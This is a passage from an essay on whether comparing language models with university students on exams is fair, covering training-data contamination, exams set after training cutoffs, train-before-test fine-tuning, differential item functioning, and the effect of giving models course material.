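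If simple programming exercises all have close equivalents in training data, standard questions about sorting or databases very likely do too. The Karlsruhe question about why Dense Passage Retrieval needs irrelevant pairs is more specialised, and the training data may contain fewer versions of it. Anthropic hasn't published the training data for Claude 3 Opus, so outsiders can't check.

### Exams newer than the model

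One remedy is to use an exam written after the developers trained the model. Zhao and colleagues looked for such cases among the science olympiads in ScienceArena and found only one model that clearly qualified. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, a few weeks before that year's international chemistry and physics olympiads. According to Zhao and colleagues, it scored 36.7 out of 60 in chemistry, where the gold medal threshold was 36.6, and 24.1 out of 30 in physics, where the threshold was 23.4. It would therefore narrowly have won gold on the theory papers in both subjects.

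The model couldn't have copied these answers from the published solutions, because the questions were new to both it and the contestants. A model that only repeated old answers wouldn't reach this level, so contamination can't fully explain high exam scores.

Newer models have done much better, but the evidence that they hadn't seen the questions is weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 29.45 out of 30 on the 2025 physics paper, which had been public for months. On the 2026 paper, set in July, it scored 29.75. If it had relied on having seen the 2025 solutions, its score should have dropped on the newer paper. But Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the 2026 results as a clean test, because they don't know the training cutoffs or exactly which version of each model they tested. They also gave the model the original images for the 2026 paper but only text for the 2025 one,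 which may have made the newer paper easier.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) tested four models in October 2025 on 433 multiple-choice questions from the 2024 and 2025 exams in electrical and computer engineering. GPT-5 did best, with 79.9% correct. If the models had memorised the older exam but not the newer one, they should have scored higher on the 2024 questions. The study found no clear difference. The odds of a correct answer in 2025 were 0.94 times the odds in 2024, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.30. Given an average score of about 75%, that interval includes anything from a drop of roughly eight percentage points to a rise of about five.

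This is a weak test, as the researchers acknowledge. Both exam papers and their official answers were public before October 2025, so the models could have seen both or neither. The researchers also used the models through Perplexity, an online service, with web search left on, so a model may have found the answer key. They therefore treat the scores as upper limits on what the models could do without looking anything up. They had no scores from human candidates, so the study can't show whether the models did better.

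Another of their results is slightly more reassuring. They translated every question from Persian into English themselves, so the English versions were new. A model that relied on recalling or finding the published text should have done better in Persian, but none did by more than a fraction of a point. This makes simple word matching less likely, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because the models could perhaps carry a memorised answer from one language to the other.

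### What a new exam leaves in place

A completely new exam prevents a model from copying answers, but the model has still been trained on questions of the same type. Bordt and von Luxburg gave the Tübingen exam to ChatGPT on 16 February 2023, the same day the students took it, so the exam can't have been in the training data. Their objection about similar exercises online still applied.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much this kind of practice can affect scores. They compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. These gaps nearly disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same practice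 before testing, a method called train-before-test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found a way to separate the effect of practice from that of memorising questions. They used two other tests in which researchers normally don't show the model a list of options, but check which of four possible answers it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage on these tests. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as ordinary multiple choice, with all four options listed, the newer models pulled ahead by roughly as much as on MMLU. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have been ahead in both formats. It seems that they had become better at multiple choice.

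Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as malpractice, and it wouldn't be malpractice for students, who also get better at multiple-choice exams by sitting many of them. But it means that a high score on a new exam can partly reflect how often the model has practised that format, even when every question is original.

Subtracting 7 or 19 points from the models' scores would not correct the Karlsruhe results. Those figures compare models with one another on short questions, and the Karlsruhe students had also practised, on old papers much closer to the exam. A lecturer could reduce the models' advantage by setting a type of question that nobody has set before, but the students would also lose the benefit of their old papers.

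## The case that fairness depends on what the score is for

A third view is that no single set of conditions makes a comparison between models and students fair, because people use exam scores to answer different questions. On this view, researchers need to decide what they want to learn from the score before they can tell which differences in preparation, time and length matter.

The principle comes from educational testing. According to the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of test scores, not to the test in general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the idea to AI, arguing that researchers should state the conclusion they hope to draw, list the assumptions it depends on, and narrow it to what the evidence supports.

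Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, gives a reason why arguments about fair comparisons often go unresolved. People can define the same competence in different ways, so two researchers who seem to disagree about the facts may be interested in different things. Some of the disagreement over exam scores arises this way, because testing whether students can cheat requires a different experiment from testing whether a model understands databases.

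### Could a student pass with a model's answers?

For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions in English and French from 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, the Swiss federal university of technology in Lausanne. The questions all came from real exams, assignments and exercise sessions, and 62% were multiple choice.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the questions under eight prompting methods that a student could easily copy. Three prompts asked directly for an answer: one gave no example, one gave a single example, and one told the model to answer as an expert. Three others had the model reason before answering: one gave no examples, one gave four, and one had it explore several lines of reasoning. The last two had the model review and revise its answer.

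GPT-4 scored 55.9% with the plainest prompt and 65.1% when told to reason first. Taking the most common of its eight answers to each question gave 65.8%, roughly what a student who knew nothing about the subject could expect. At least one of the eight answers was right for 85.1% of the questions. A student would need to pick out the right answer every time to score that high, and eight attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes include the right option by luck.

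Using the most common answer, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on multiple-choice questions in 89% of the courses, and on open questions in 77%. With a pass mark of 70%, it passed only 38% of the courses on multiple choice. These results are for models from late 2023, and current ones would surely do better.

Borges and colleagues did not need to test the models under the same conditions as the students. A student who cheats on a take-home assignment can paste in the lecture notes, spend all evening on it and hand in as many pages as the assignment allows. The model should therefore get whatever preparation, time and length that student could give it. The right comparison for its score is then the pass mark. The student average matters only where lecturers adjust grades to the performance of the class, as they do at Karlsruhe.

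The experiment does need to resemble real cheating. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026) describes a good way to choose the models. The researchers asked students on an Estonian programming course which chatbots they used, then gave those chatbots the course's unaltered tests in Estonian. Marking should be realistic too. In *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (2023), lecturers at New York University Abu Dhabi supplied students' answers to compare with ChatGPT's, and were instructed not to tell the graders that ChatGPT had written some of the submissions.

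The EPFL study was less realistic in this respect, because GPT-4 marked most of the open answers. The study also left out laboratory and project work, so "passing a course" means reaching a certain percentage on the course's text questions. Borges and colleagues also note that students can't directly use a chatbot in a supervised closed-book exam.

### Does the model know the subject?

Here researchers should remove what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary factors, for example by explaining the lecturer's notation to the model. They needn't give it a semester of study, since the question is what it knows, not how it learned it. Giving the model the students' time limit wouldn't help much. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, consider processing speed an uninformative trait in AI systems. If speed isn't part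 of the subject, giving the students more time would be better. The model and the students should have the same limit on answer length, unless the marker can reliably ignore padding.

Even with these changes, an exam may not measure the same thing in a model as in a student. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in AI Snake Oil, crediting the linguist Emily Bender with the point that human tests lack construct validity when applied to bots. An exam covers only a small part of a subject, but lecturers generalise from it because a student who can answer its questions can usually handle related problems too. A model that has trained on many similar questions may get by with much shallower reasoning, in which case its marks are weaker evidence of how it would handle problems outside the exam.

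There is some evidence that correct answers can mislead in this way. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of models, reports that top reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 have matched human accuracy while often relying on shortcuts the test designers didn't intend.

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that designers calibrate a test on a particular human population, and that its scores needn't mean the same thing outside it. They compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot had died.

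The analogy with taking a robot arm's pulse is less convincing for a university exam than for a personality test, because a correct proof is correct whoever wrote it. A model's marks show what it achieved on the questions it was given. It is doubtful whether they also show how well it would do on the rest of the subject, but researchers can test this.

### Does each question work the same way for both?

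Psychologists would begin by checking for measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have the same chance of each score whatever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the ability behind it, g is the group, and F gives the probability of each range of scores. Among test takers with the same ability level y, those probabilities should be the same in every group.

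A simple model of a single question shows how this can fail. The score on question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where αᵢ is a starting level, λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on ability, and εᵢ is noise. If αᵢ is higher for models, the question is easier for them than for equally able students. If λᵢ differs, the question is better evidence of ability in one group than in the other. For a model that has memorised a particular proof, λᵢ would be close to zero, because it would get full marks whatever its general ability.

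*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls invariance a formal requirement for treating a difference in average scores as a real difference in the underlying construct. Most of the checks so far concern personality. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' answers depended on the supposed traits in a substantially different way from people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models also tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite. But personality questionnaires have no right answers, so these failures may not carry over to exams.

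The usual check on exams is for differential item functioning (DIF). A question has DIF if it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. For example, a mathematics question written in difficult prose may have DIF against students working in a second language.

In 2026, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied this check to chatbots and students in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 school students had taken and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 candidates. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered each test 20 times.

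For each question, the researchers measured a person's or chatbot's ability by the score on all the other questions. They then used logistic regression, a standard way to model the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether chatbots and people of the same ability had different chances of answering correctly. The chances differed on 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots. This flagged no entrance exam questions and only a few chemistry questions, mostly ones that separated strong students from weak ones poorly.

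These are five of the flagged chemistry questions, with the demands that two subject experts identified.

| Question | Students correct (%) | Chatbots correct (%) | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42.9 | 91.7 | Keeping track of concentration as a solution changes |
| 17 | 48.4 | 97.9 | Applying conservation of matter to a whole system |
| 6 | 91.8 | 47.9 | Interpreting diagrams of solutions |
| 14 | 82.7 | 45.8 | Calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps |
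| 15 | 78.3 | 36.5 | Seeing what "the same conditions" implies about gas volumes |

Averaged over all 22 questions, the students scored about 71% and the chatbots about 76%, but on some individual questions the two groups differed by 40 or 50 points, in both directions. An exam with more questions like 16 and 17 would put the chatbots far ahead, while one with more like 14 and 15 would put them far behind. A lecturer could produce either result unintentionally while choosing sensible chemistry questions.

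The study has limits. Zeinfeld and colleagues pooled old and new chatbots, which performed very differently. Twenty runs of one chatbot also vary much less than twenty students. The newer chatbots may have seen some of the questions in training. When the experts looked for reasons, they already knew which questions favoured the chatbots, and they didn't examine the unflagged questions for comparison. The explanations in the table are therefore less certain than the differences in score.

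DIF analysis also can't detect an advantage that makes every question easier by about the same amount, because it measures ability by the score on the rest of the same test. If unlimited time raised a model's marks evenly across an exam, the gain would look like greater ability.

Nobody could run this analysis on the published Karlsruhe results, because Dinh and colleagues had class averages rather than individual students' answers. The modest correlations between the models' and students' marks are consistent with DIF. Language could add to the problem, because some of the exams were in German. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and other languages. On average, 48.3% of the questions in a school mathematics test and 31.8% of those in MMLU showed significant DIF relative to English.

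### Does the model learn from a course as well as a student does?

If the score is meant to compare how much a model and students learn from a course, their preparation has to match closely. Both should get the same lectures, notes and exercises, and both should take one test before the course and another after it. A single exam at the end isn't enough, because a model that scores 90% after reading the notes might have scored 88% without them.

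A course on a familiar subject would also leave a strong model little room to improve. Researchers would learn more by teaching something that isn't in the training data, such as a programming language invented for the experiment. Test time and answer length matter less here, as long as they stay the same before and after the course, because they affect both scores. Equal study time would mean little when a model can read a semester's notes almost at once, so researchers should instead report how long the model and the students each took.

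Researchers who ask whether a model does as well as students also have to decide whether it matters how many examples each learned from. The model could earn as many marks as the students but need far more examples to do it. Buckner mentions AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. It trained on more than 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against versions of itself, whereas Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that human learning also involves more examples than people usually assume. Even so, a researcher who cares about efficiency would judge such a comparison differently from one who cares only about the final result.

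The Karlsruhe and EPFL scores can't answer this question in either form, since neither study taught the models a course.

### Could the model do the work the degree prepares people for?

If the score is meant to show how useful a model would be at work, the test conditions should resemble the workplace more than the exam hall. Professionals can look things up, so the model and the students should both have the internet and the files the job provides. They don't need to take the same amount of time. Finishing a report in two minutes benefits an employer, so the researcher should record a model's speed rather than control for it. Answers can also differ in length, but someone has to read them, and a long answer that buries the useful part is worth less than a short one.

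In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that professional exams, especially the American bar exam for lawyers, give too much weight to subject knowledge, where language models are strongest, and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard format. They write that GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% of bar exam takers "tells us remarkably little" about its ability to practise law.

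GPT-4's results gave some support to this objection. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, the researcher Eric Martinez points out that GPT-4 did particularly badly on the essays compared with practising lawyers. The essays are closer to a lawyer's daily work than the rest of the exam. Models have improved greatly since then, but the objection is about what the exam leaves out, so higher scores don't resolve it.

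Employers can rely on university exams when they hire people because people who pass usually have other abilities that the exam didn't test, such as remembering what a client said last week. With a model, an employer would have to check those abilities separately. No More Marking suggests evaluating models the way employers evaluate new staff, with a trial period on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather study professionals who use AI than compare professionals with a bot.

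*When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) discusses English tests for university applicants, who may later write their coursework with AI. A mark for unaided writing is still evidence of how well an applicant writes unaided, but a university that wants to predict success in AI-assisted work needs further evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that designers of tests for people working with AI first show that the AI alone does not pass, and then use one fixed version of it. Designers would therefore need a study much like EPFL's before they could measure what the person contributes.

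### Which side did the unfairness help?

Researchers often have to compare results obtained under different conditions. These comparisons can still be useful if it is clear which side each difference helped. Suppose a runner wins a race while carrying a heavy rucksack. The rucksack is no reason to doubt that the runner was faster. If the runner had instead started ten metres ahead, they would have been faster only if they won by more than ten metres.

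The same reasoning works for exam scores. Let L be the model's measured lead over the students, T the lead it would have had under fair conditions, A the marks it gained from its advantages and H the marks it lost through its handicaps. If these effects simply add up, then

L = T + A − H, and so T = L − A + H.

If the model had only handicaps, its fair lead is at least as large as its measured lead, even if nobody knows how many points the handicaps took away. If it had only advantages, its fair lead is smaller, and could be negative unless someone can show that the advantages added fewer points than the measured lead. When the model loses despite an advantage, the result is strong evidence against it, but when it loses with a handicap, the handicap may be the reason.

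Sometimes a test's design is enough to tell whether its scores overstate or understate a model's ability. Zhou and colleagues note that contamination makes a model look more able than it is, whereas packing many small tasks into one question makes it look less able. For example, if a question contains ten additions and gives credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would get the whole question right only about 60% of the time, even though the individual additions are no harder.

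Borges and colleagues reported several biases in the EPFL study and the direction of each. Students could have improved the chatbot's answers by working with it interactively, so in that respect the study understated how easily they could cheat. That bias doesn't weaken the finding that GPT-4 could pass many courses. Leaving out questions with diagrams probably raised the scores, and about 57% of the material collected did not qualify for the study. Nobody knows how large that effect was, so the finding is well supported only for text questions.

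They found that the marks GPT-4 gave were about 2.75% higher on average than those of human graders, which is too little to affect the overall result. But in individual courses the gap averaged 8.5% and reached 26% in one case. If GPT-4 narrowly passed a course on open questions, it might therefore have failed with a human marker.

Unlimited time, longer answers and any exam questions in the training data raised Claude 3 Opus's 14.1-point lead at Karlsruhe, while missing the course lowered it. Dinh and colleagues did not estimate the size of either effect. If the advantages were worth 5 points and the disadvantage 10, Claude's fair lead would be 19.1 points. If the advantages were worth 20 points and the disadvantage 3, Claude would have finished 2.9 points behind.

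Still, the lead would disappear only if the advantages outweighed the handicaps by at least 14.1 points. If lack of time explained the whole gap, the class would have earned nearly a third more marks with no time limit.

The purpose of the score also determines what belongs in A and H. If the concern is cheating on a take-home version of the exam, long answers and unlimited time are no reason to lower Claude's score, because a cheating student would have them too. The missing lecture notes still count as a handicap because the student could paste them in, so in that respect the score may understate the risk. If the question is whether Claude knew more computer science than the students, both adjustments matter. Estimating them would require testing students without a time limit and giving models the course material.

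## Whether course material raises a model's score

A few researchers have given models the same course material that the students had. The gains were mostly small, and in some cases the model did worse.

### A control systems course in Illinois

Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, had ChatGPT do all the work for a course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It is a required course for third-year aerospace students on aerospace control systems, the mathematics of keeping an aircraft or spacecraft steady and on its intended path. In autumn 2024 it included about 115 pieces of work across homework, two midterms, three programming projects and a final exam.

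The researchers imitated a student who wants to make as little effort as possible. They used the free version of ChatGPT and presented the questions as screenshots, as typed text, and as text preceded by some of the lecture notes. They picked the notes themselves, including only those on the concepts that a question tested.

With screenshots and typed text, the researchers recorded marks for a single attempt and for several. On homework, the model could try again after learning that an answer was wrong. On exams, they sent follow-up messages about checking the mathematics. With the notes, they could record only marks for several attempts, because the notes and the question didn't fit into one message. The last two columns below therefore give the fairest comparison.

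| Work | Typed text, one attempt (%) | Typed text, several attempts (%) | With notes, several attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm exams | 86.7 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Final exam, written part | 83.8 | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| Final exam, auto-graded part | 94.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Homework, numerical problems | 84.2 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Project code | 56.2 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| Project reports | 62.8 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

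The notes added between 0.9 and 1.9 points to every kind of work, including three kinds of homework not in the table, so the gain is probably real. The exact figures for the exams are less certain because homework made up 92 of the 115 pieces of work, leaving only about twenty for the exams. Extra attempts added about as much as the notes did, and twice as much on the midterms.

With notes, the model averaged 89.7% on the exams, and the class averaged 84.8%. Without them, the model would have scored less than two points lower, still above the class average. Over the whole course, the model scored 82.2%, below the class average of 85.0%, mainly because it did poorly on the projects.

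Most of the written problems on the final exam were midterm problems with small changes, and the students had already received the midterm solutions. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave the model those solutions too, its marks hardly changed. They took this as a sign that the model was bad at applying a worked solution to a similar problem.

Some of the scores were already close to 100%, which limited how much the notes could add. In the auto-graded part of the final, the model lost only 3.8 points without notes and regained 1.2 of them with notes. But in the written part it lost 15.4 points without notes and regained only 1.9, so something else must have limited the gain there.

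The most likely reason the course notes helped so little is that the model already knew the material. Control theory is a standard subject, the web has plenty of textbooks and solved problems on it, and the notes covered basic concepts. If a model loses marks through algebra mistakes, another explanation of the theory won't help. Splitting the notes and the question across messages may also have reduced the gain, since the model had to connect the two. Newer models can process far more text at once, but they would also lose fewer marks without notes.

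The projects had the most room for improvement, but the notes added less than a point. The model's reports tended to use methods well beyond an undergraduate course and to give very precise figures without justifying them. Students learn what level to write at from feedback and examples, which a few pages on the relevant concepts don't replace.

### Textbooks, class notes and study guides

Results from other courses are less consistent. Dakshit and Sinha Roy (2025), in *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus*, tested Gemma 3, a small model from Google, on exams from three calculus courses at an American institution. They supplied material from a textbook and the course notes through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program cuts the material into short passages, finds those that best match the question and adds them to the prompt. They also tried another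 way of supplying the passages, called contextual retrieval. A mathematics lecturer marked all the model's answers by the same rules used for students.

| Exam | Gemma alone (%) | With RAG (%) | With contextual retrieval (%) | Class average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus I, first exam | 62.9 | 70.0 | 65.7 | 88.8 |
| Calculus II, first exam | 80.0 | 81.7 | 75.0 | 89.6 |
| Calculus III, second exam | 74.0 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 80.3 |

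RAG raised Gemma's score in Calculus I. The small gain in Calculus II may be an arithmetic slip, because Gemma alone earned 49 of 60 points, which is 81.7%, not the reported 80.0%. In Calculus III, Gemma scored 22 points lower with RAG. Dakshit and Sinha Roy suspect that badly matched passages caused the drop. Many of Gemma's mistakes were also ones that a textbook doesn't prevent. For example, it failed to work out that the natural logarithm of e is 1, and it sometimes wrote √(x+2) as √x + 2.

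Law professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 eight final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students, according to their conclusions reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). For one exam, they ran the model again with the professor's full class notes, which were 70,000 words long, and it did slightly worse. They stress that this is a single data point, but they find it plausible because models can do worse when they have more text to deal with.

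A little course material would probably have helped o3 a lot on another Maryland exam, administrative law. This was its worst exam, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The US Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision overruled *Chevron*, a leading case in the field, after o3's training data ended, so the model had no information about the change. One page about *Loper Bright* might have raised its score more than 70,000 words of notes on law that its training data already covered.

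Lin and Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, tested NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, on 121 dermatology questions from a question bank for the US medical licensing exam. In one version they uploaded 884 pages of study guides that medical students at their university had written for themselves. In the other they uploaded a blank page, because the tool doesn't work without a document.

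NotebookLM got 74.4% of the questions right with the study guides and 66.9% with the blank page. Much of this gap arose because the blank-page version often failed to choose an answer. On the 99 questions where it always chose one, it got 77.8% right. The guides seemed to help with fairly easy questions, where the score rose from 27 to 34 out of 38, but the score fell from 18 to 15 out of 26 on a harder group. Lin and Cho think the harder questions lacked the keywords the tool needed to find the right pages. ChatGPT-4o Mini scored 84.3% without notes, so the choice of model mattered more than the guides. All of these were free models from December 2024.

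A short description of the course can help a model more than the course material itself. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of models as language teachers, researchers asked GPT-4o to find the specialist terms in five sentences from an English course on food science. With a general prompt, it found 4 of the 18 terms. When the prompt described the course and mentioned that the class had just studied lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, it found 17. Adding passages from textbooks and lectures did not raise the total.

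GPT-4o must have learned most of these terms in training, and the description indicated which ones mattered in this course. Millière and Rathkopf would probably call the missing description an auxiliary factor, since without it the model's output didn't show all it had learned. Five sentences are very little evidence, but if exams work the same way, one paragraph about the course could remove a good part of a model's disadvantage.

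### When the model doesn't know the content

The pretraining data of the models in these tests probably included most of the content. Notes should help more when the content is new to the model, and tests outside university courses support this.

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger model on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, which produces energy by compressing a tiny capsule of fuel. Gemma 4, the smaller model, scored 34.7% from memory and 48.5% when a search tool supplied research literature. GPT-5.4, the larger model, improved only from 63.2% to 63.9%. Over a third of the marks were still available, so a ceiling effect can't explain the small improvement. GPT-5.4 may already have been able to recall the relevant facts and lost marks in applying them.

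This suggests that putting the lecture notes in the prompt would have helped the weaker models at Karlsruhe more than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4V. With the notes, some of the five models that scored below the students might have scored above them.

Testing models on fictional content removes almost all the benefit of prior knowledge. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on questions about Aventuria, an invented world. Without the source text, both got ratings close to the minimum, and with it they did far better. The few questions they got right without the text were about facts that also hold in the real world, such as how mangroves take root. The larger model did no better than the smaller one, though its wrong answers may have sounded more convincing because they used names that exist in Aventuria.

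*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of this kind. Experts wrote or collected 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the legal system of an imaginary country or the rules of a new programming language. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this material. A model without the material solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Ten leading models given the material solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

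The scoring makes these results look worse than they would in an exam. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all its criteria, and the average task has about 17. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time would meet all 17 only about 17% of the time. A lecturer who gives part marks would give such answers around 90%.

Some of the material contradicts what models learned in training, for example by changing a scientific definition. Lecturers can similarly define a finite automaton differently from most textbooks. Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from models ignoring the material. A model with the lecture notes in its prompt might therefore still use the textbook definition and lose marks. These results date from February 2026, and newer models may follow such material more closely.

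An ordinary university course is much less strange than an imaginary legal system, because even a lecturer with unusual views takes most of the theory from published work. The most useful experiment would compare answers written with and without the course material, on a course where the lecturer's own framework matters. The Karlsruhe exam in human–computer interaction would be a good candidate, because the markers thought the models lacked context there and most of the student averages already exist. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

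### Giving every model the same practice

Researchers can also prepare a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used fine-tuning to give every model the same practice in their train-before-test experiment.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Guessing is almost useless on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

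Before they could tell whether newer models had an unfair advantage, the researchers had to allow for the amount of computation behind each model, since models that use more in pretraining usually score higher. They estimated this by multiplying a model's number of parameters by its number of training tokens and then by six. Then they fitted the following equation to the scores of the 56 models:

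A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. Below the threshold c, accuracy stays at r. Above it, each doubling of computation raises accuracy by the same amount, which depends on α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models that used the same computation. The leads of about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K are estimates of θ.

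The researchers chose November 2023 because developers' reports began around then to mention pretraining methods that could also prepare models for tests. For example, some developers added instructions with sample answers to the training data, and others rewrote part of the data as questions and answers.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model went through the material three times and then took the test again. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only slightly, which makes sense if the newer ones had already had similar practice.

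Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tried to create the same lead on purpose. Using only older models, they compared the originals with copies trained once on the practice material. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When the researchers fully trained both groups on the practice material, the difference disappeared again.

Most of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from practice with its multiple-choice format. Their lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8 when the models had to answer the same questions without a list of options.

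A model without this practice can look much less able than it is. Pythia, a family of older models, did no better than guessing on either test, while the Qwen 1.5 models did well. After the same fine-tuning, Pythia models scored about as well as Qwen models trained with similar amounts of computation. A researcher who compared an unprepared Pythia model with a class of students would have learned almost nothing about how well the model could do with practice.

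Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal part of preparing for races.

The method also makes model rankings more consistent across tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied it to 61 models and 24 tests in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They measured consistency with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two tests rank all the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are exactly opposite. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two tests therefore put a given pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

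Zhang and colleagues say that train-before-test measures a model's potential, while ordinary testing still measures how well the model works as released. They tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters and used only tests with at least 1,000 practice examples. A university course has far fewer. The ten exams in SciEx have only 154 questions in total.

### Practising on the questions themselves

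Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, looked for a method that needs almost no practice material, and also found that the choice of material can affect a model's score. They fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The choice of collection alone changed its score by more than 16 points, which is more than Claude's lead over the students at Karlsruhe.

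The researchers' own method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the first of two stages, the model practises on one question with a known correct answer. It writes 32 answers at a time and is rewarded for the correct ones. This mainly teaches the model what an answer should look like.

The model then trains on the test's own questions, without the correct answers. It again writes 32 answers to each question, and the training treats the most common one as correct. If 20 of the 32 answers to a problem are "12", those 20 earn the reward. This works as long as the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

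The single solved question can be essential. When the researchers left it out for a small model on a medical test, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, since repeating one answer is an easy way to make its answers agree with each other.

Wang and Heckel used their method on the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model and on several versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The published scores of those versions were on average 27 points higher than the original's. After the two-stage practice, this gap almost disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, was one of the few versions that still scored higher than the original.

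The 27 points may exaggerate the effect of practice. Most of the earlier scores came from the other teams' papers, so the testing conditions may have differed. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens in their own tests, which could have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. Even so, the original model improved greatly from one solved problem and practice on unsolved ones, so it must already have had much of the ability that the test measures.

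They found something similar in medicine using MIMIC-CDM, a test in which models diagnose patients from their history, examination findings, laboratory results and scan reports. MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, went from 69.4% to 86% after the two-stage practice. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, matched human doctors. The practice gave the models almost no new medical information, since they saw the correct diagnosis for only one case.

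This comparison with doctors also involves unequal preparation. The models had just practised on the same cases they were tested on, while the doctors' scores came from an earlier study. The second stage would be like giving a student a university exam paper in advance without the answers, which would count as cheating.

A model may get most of the benefit of practice without seeing the test questions beforehand. Wang and Heckel let several models practise on half of MATH500 and then tested them on the other half. The models did almost as well on the new questions as on the ones they had practised. A researcher could therefore let a model practise on last year's exam paper and test it on this year's.

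The method is harder to use for long written answers. Two correct proofs can look completely different, so there may be no most common answer to reward. Wang and Heckel mention the same difficulty with code. For many of the Karlsruhe questions, researchers would need another form of practice, such as old answers that the lecturer has marked.

### Preparing a model as students prepare

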